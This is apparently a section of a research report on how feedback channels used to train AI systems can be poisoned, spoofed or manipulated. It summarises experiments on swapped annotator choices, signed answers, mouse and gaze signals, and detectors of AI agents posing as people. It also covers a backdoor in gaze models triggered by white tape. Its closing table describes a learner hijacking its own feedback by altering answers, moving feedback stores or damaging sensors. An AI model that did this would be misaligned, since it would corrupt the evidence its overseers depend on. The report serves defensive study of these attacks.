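People may not notice when someone changes their answers. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 annotators chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice. Four times per annotator, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Annotators detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, 39 of the 50 missed all four, and many justified a choice they had not made.

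Asking someone to explain a recorded answer is therefore a weak check on whether the record is correct. Showing both replies again might work better, but the experiment did not test this. The swaps may also have lasting effects. Wu cites earlier research in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions, so an attacker who alters someone's recorded answer and shows it to them might also change their mind.

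An operator could replace human annotators with AI models, but these have weaknesses of their own. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. When Wu stated their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

Persuasion is harder to detect than any of these effects, because a persuaded resident will answer sincerely and consistently however the operator asks.

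### Proving who answered

An operator can make impersonation harder by asking people to sign their answers digitally. Each person's device holds a secret key, which it uses to calculate a code, called a signature, from the answer. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the answer has changed. A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not that the owner did. If malicious software changes the answer before the device signs it, the false answer will pass the check, and Wu's experiment suggests that many owners wouldn't notice.

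Signatures don't stop one person from holding many keys. Proof of personhood addresses this by giving each human a single credential, for instance after an official checks their passport or meets them. This would stop the resident who wanted to move the median parking weight from opening four more accounts. Survey companies already use weaker checks. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) recommends verifying respondents through phone numbers, public records and location. Any credential that can be transferred may end up for sale, as the worker numbers did.

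Neither measure stops bribery or coercion, and signatures can make both easier. A resident who sells an answer can show the buyer the signed record as proof. Secret ballots prevent this by giving voters no proof of how they voted. An operator could let residents privately replace their answers later and count only the last one, but buyers must not be able to find out whether a resident has replaced an answer.

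Choosing respondents at random gives some protection against bribery. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, 70% of whom want the park, and the operator asks 25 of them. An attacker who bribes 500 residents at random to support the car park lowers the expected share for the park only to 66.5%. But if the attacker learns the 25 names, and 18 of those people want the park, bribing six of the 18 would reverse the result. The operator must therefore keep the names secret until everyone has answered.

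Authentication also reduces people's privacy somewhat. A file that links names to opinions would be valuable to an employer, a political party or a blackmailer, and people who fear a leak may hide unpopular views. A credential can instead reveal only that its holder is a distinct person. That protects anonymity, but the operator can then no longer check a suspicious answer by calling the person named on it, as the air district did to find its forgeries.

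Some people will be unable or unwilling to authenticate themselves, and leaving them out can change the result. Suppose 530 of 1,000 residents want the park. One hundred have no suitable identity document, and 90 of those want the park. Among the 900 who can answer, 440 want it, or 49%. The operator would conclude that most residents prefer the car park, although every answer it received was genuine.

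### Using a few questions to read a stream

An operator can combine direct questions with observation, because a few answers can help a learner interpret a much larger set of behavioural records. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested this with posts from X. Each of 1,079 people rated 30 posts for how strongly they expressed 19 basic values, such as equality, tradition and humility, which produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts.

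People often disagreed about which values a post expressed. The average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201, where 1 means identical rankings of the values and 0 means unrelated rankings. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for others in it, but they disagreed about whether it also expressed humility.

Each participant also answered 25 calibration questions chosen to reveal such differences. In a pilot, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, giving 570 combinations of post and value. The researchers identified the 25 main patterns of disagreement among the raters and, for each pattern, picked the combination that reflected it most strongly. A model could then use a new person's 25 answers to adjust its predictions of how that person would read other posts.

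| What the researchers compared with a person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted with the person's 25 answers | 0.334 |

The final model agreed with people 66% better than they agreed with one another. Most of its improvement over the original GPT-4o came from training on shared judgements. The calibration answers raised the correlation modestly, from 0.294 to 0.334, but they required only 25 short questions per person, and the gain applied to posts the model had not seen in training.

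The result supports combining the two sources, but it concerns how readers interpret posts, not what the writers want. For eight of the 19 values, though, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in posts. Epstein and colleagues tested no attacks. Calibration would not expose a forged post, and someone who answered the 25 questions in another person's name could distort how the model interprets every later post for that person. The calibration answers would therefore need stronger protection than any single post.

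### What closer observation gains

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1–3% of chatbot users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, and that frequent requests for feedback can annoy them. Developers therefore want to learn from what people do anyway, such as copying a reply, scrolling through it or looking at it.

These signals are hard to interpret even when nobody forges them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copied reply with a simple formula:

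$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the reply, $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it, and $Y$ is 1 if the user copies it. Suppose users like 80% of both factual answers and friendly chat, but copy 60% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat they like. They then copy 48% of all factual answers and 4% of all chat. A learner that treats every uncopied reply as disliked would infer that users like factual answers twelve times as often as chat.

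Wang and colleagues' method estimates separately how likely a user is to like a reply and how likely the user is to act. It treats copying a reply as proof that the user liked it, so a forged copy action would count as much as a real one. The experiments used existing ratings to simulate copying and assumed that users were honest.

Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 Mechanical Turk workers and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking as they read chatbot replies. A reward model then predicted which of two replies each worker preferred. The researchers used these predictions to train eight small language models with a version of DPO, and another model scored the resulting replies from 1 to 10.

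| Evidence used by the reward model | Preferences predicted correctly | Improvement in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and replies | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, with basic facts such as reply length | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, with the same basic facts | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze, with the same basic facts | 64% | 0.19 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so mouse and gaze data together gave a useful but weak signal. Gaze data slightly improved the predictions but reduced the benefit of training, perhaps because webcam estimates are noisy. Mouse data was most informative for long replies, which required scrolling. Closer observation therefore didn't always help, since gaze tracking was more intrusive than mouse tracking but less useful. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mice or eyes without consent.

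They did not test forged signals. The reward model relied heavily on how long people spent on each reply and how far they read. Both would be easy to fake, since a worker or a script could leave the mouse over a chosen reply and scroll slowly to the end. People may also read a reply carefully because they disagree with it.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mouse data can at least reveal that a respondent is an AI. The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, controlled a web browser. Three detectors trained only to separate humans from conventional bots classified 30–39% of these sessions as human, while a fourth caught them all. Detectors trained with AI agents as a separate category caught every agent, even when it replayed mouse paths recorded from real people.

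The new detectors succeeded because the software that connected Claude to the browser does not produce all the small signals that a physical mouse sends as it moves and scrolls. An agent that sent its commands through a real or convincingly simulated mouse might leave no such trace. The human recordings also came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, whereas the agents filled in forms and read web pages, which may have made humans and agents easier to tell apart.

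Gaze data has another weakness, because a model has to work out from an image where someone is looking. *SecureGaze* (2025) describes backdoors that an attacker can plant in such a model through its training data. In one demonstration, a piece of white paper tape triggered the backdoor. The model can report the wrong direction even when the person's eyes and the camera are working normally. The same kind of attack could mislead PreDCA if it used such a model to interpret recordings of its user.

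### How the channels compare

In the table below, "shown by experiment" includes simulations and tests of a single component, such as a gaze model. "Argued from theory" means that researchers have described how an attack could work, or that the possibility of an attack follows from how the channel works. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described so far tried the attack on that kind of channel.

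| Channel | Outside poisoning | Spoofing | Hijacking by the learner | Manipulation of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived data | **Shown by experiment:** a few flipped labels planted backdoors | **Argued from theory:** invented authors can outvote genuine ones | **Argued from theory:** the learner gains if its goal depends on what the archive will later contain | **Argued from theory:** earlier propaganda may have shaped genuine records |
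| Live logs | **Shown by experiment:** prompts and votes taught a chatbot falsehoods | **Shown by experiment:** simulated false votes changed a leaderboard | **Shown by experiment:** simulated agents moved the blocks that stored their feedback | **Shown by experiment:** recommenders shifted simulated users' tastes |
| Authenticated questions | **Argued from theory:** signatures expose later changes but not lies by the signer | **Untested:** Westwood's program faced attention checks, not strong identity checks | **Argued from theory:** a learner that controls the device could change an answer before it is signed | **Shown by experiment:** wording changed people's answers, and most missed swapped choices |
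| Close observation of a person | **Shown by experiment:** poisoned training data planted backdoors in gaze models | **Untested:** researchers disguised agents as people but did not forge signs of preference | **Argued from theory:** a learner could damage the sensor or cable that carries its evidence | **Argued from theory:** a manipulated person's actions would mislead even a perfect sensor |
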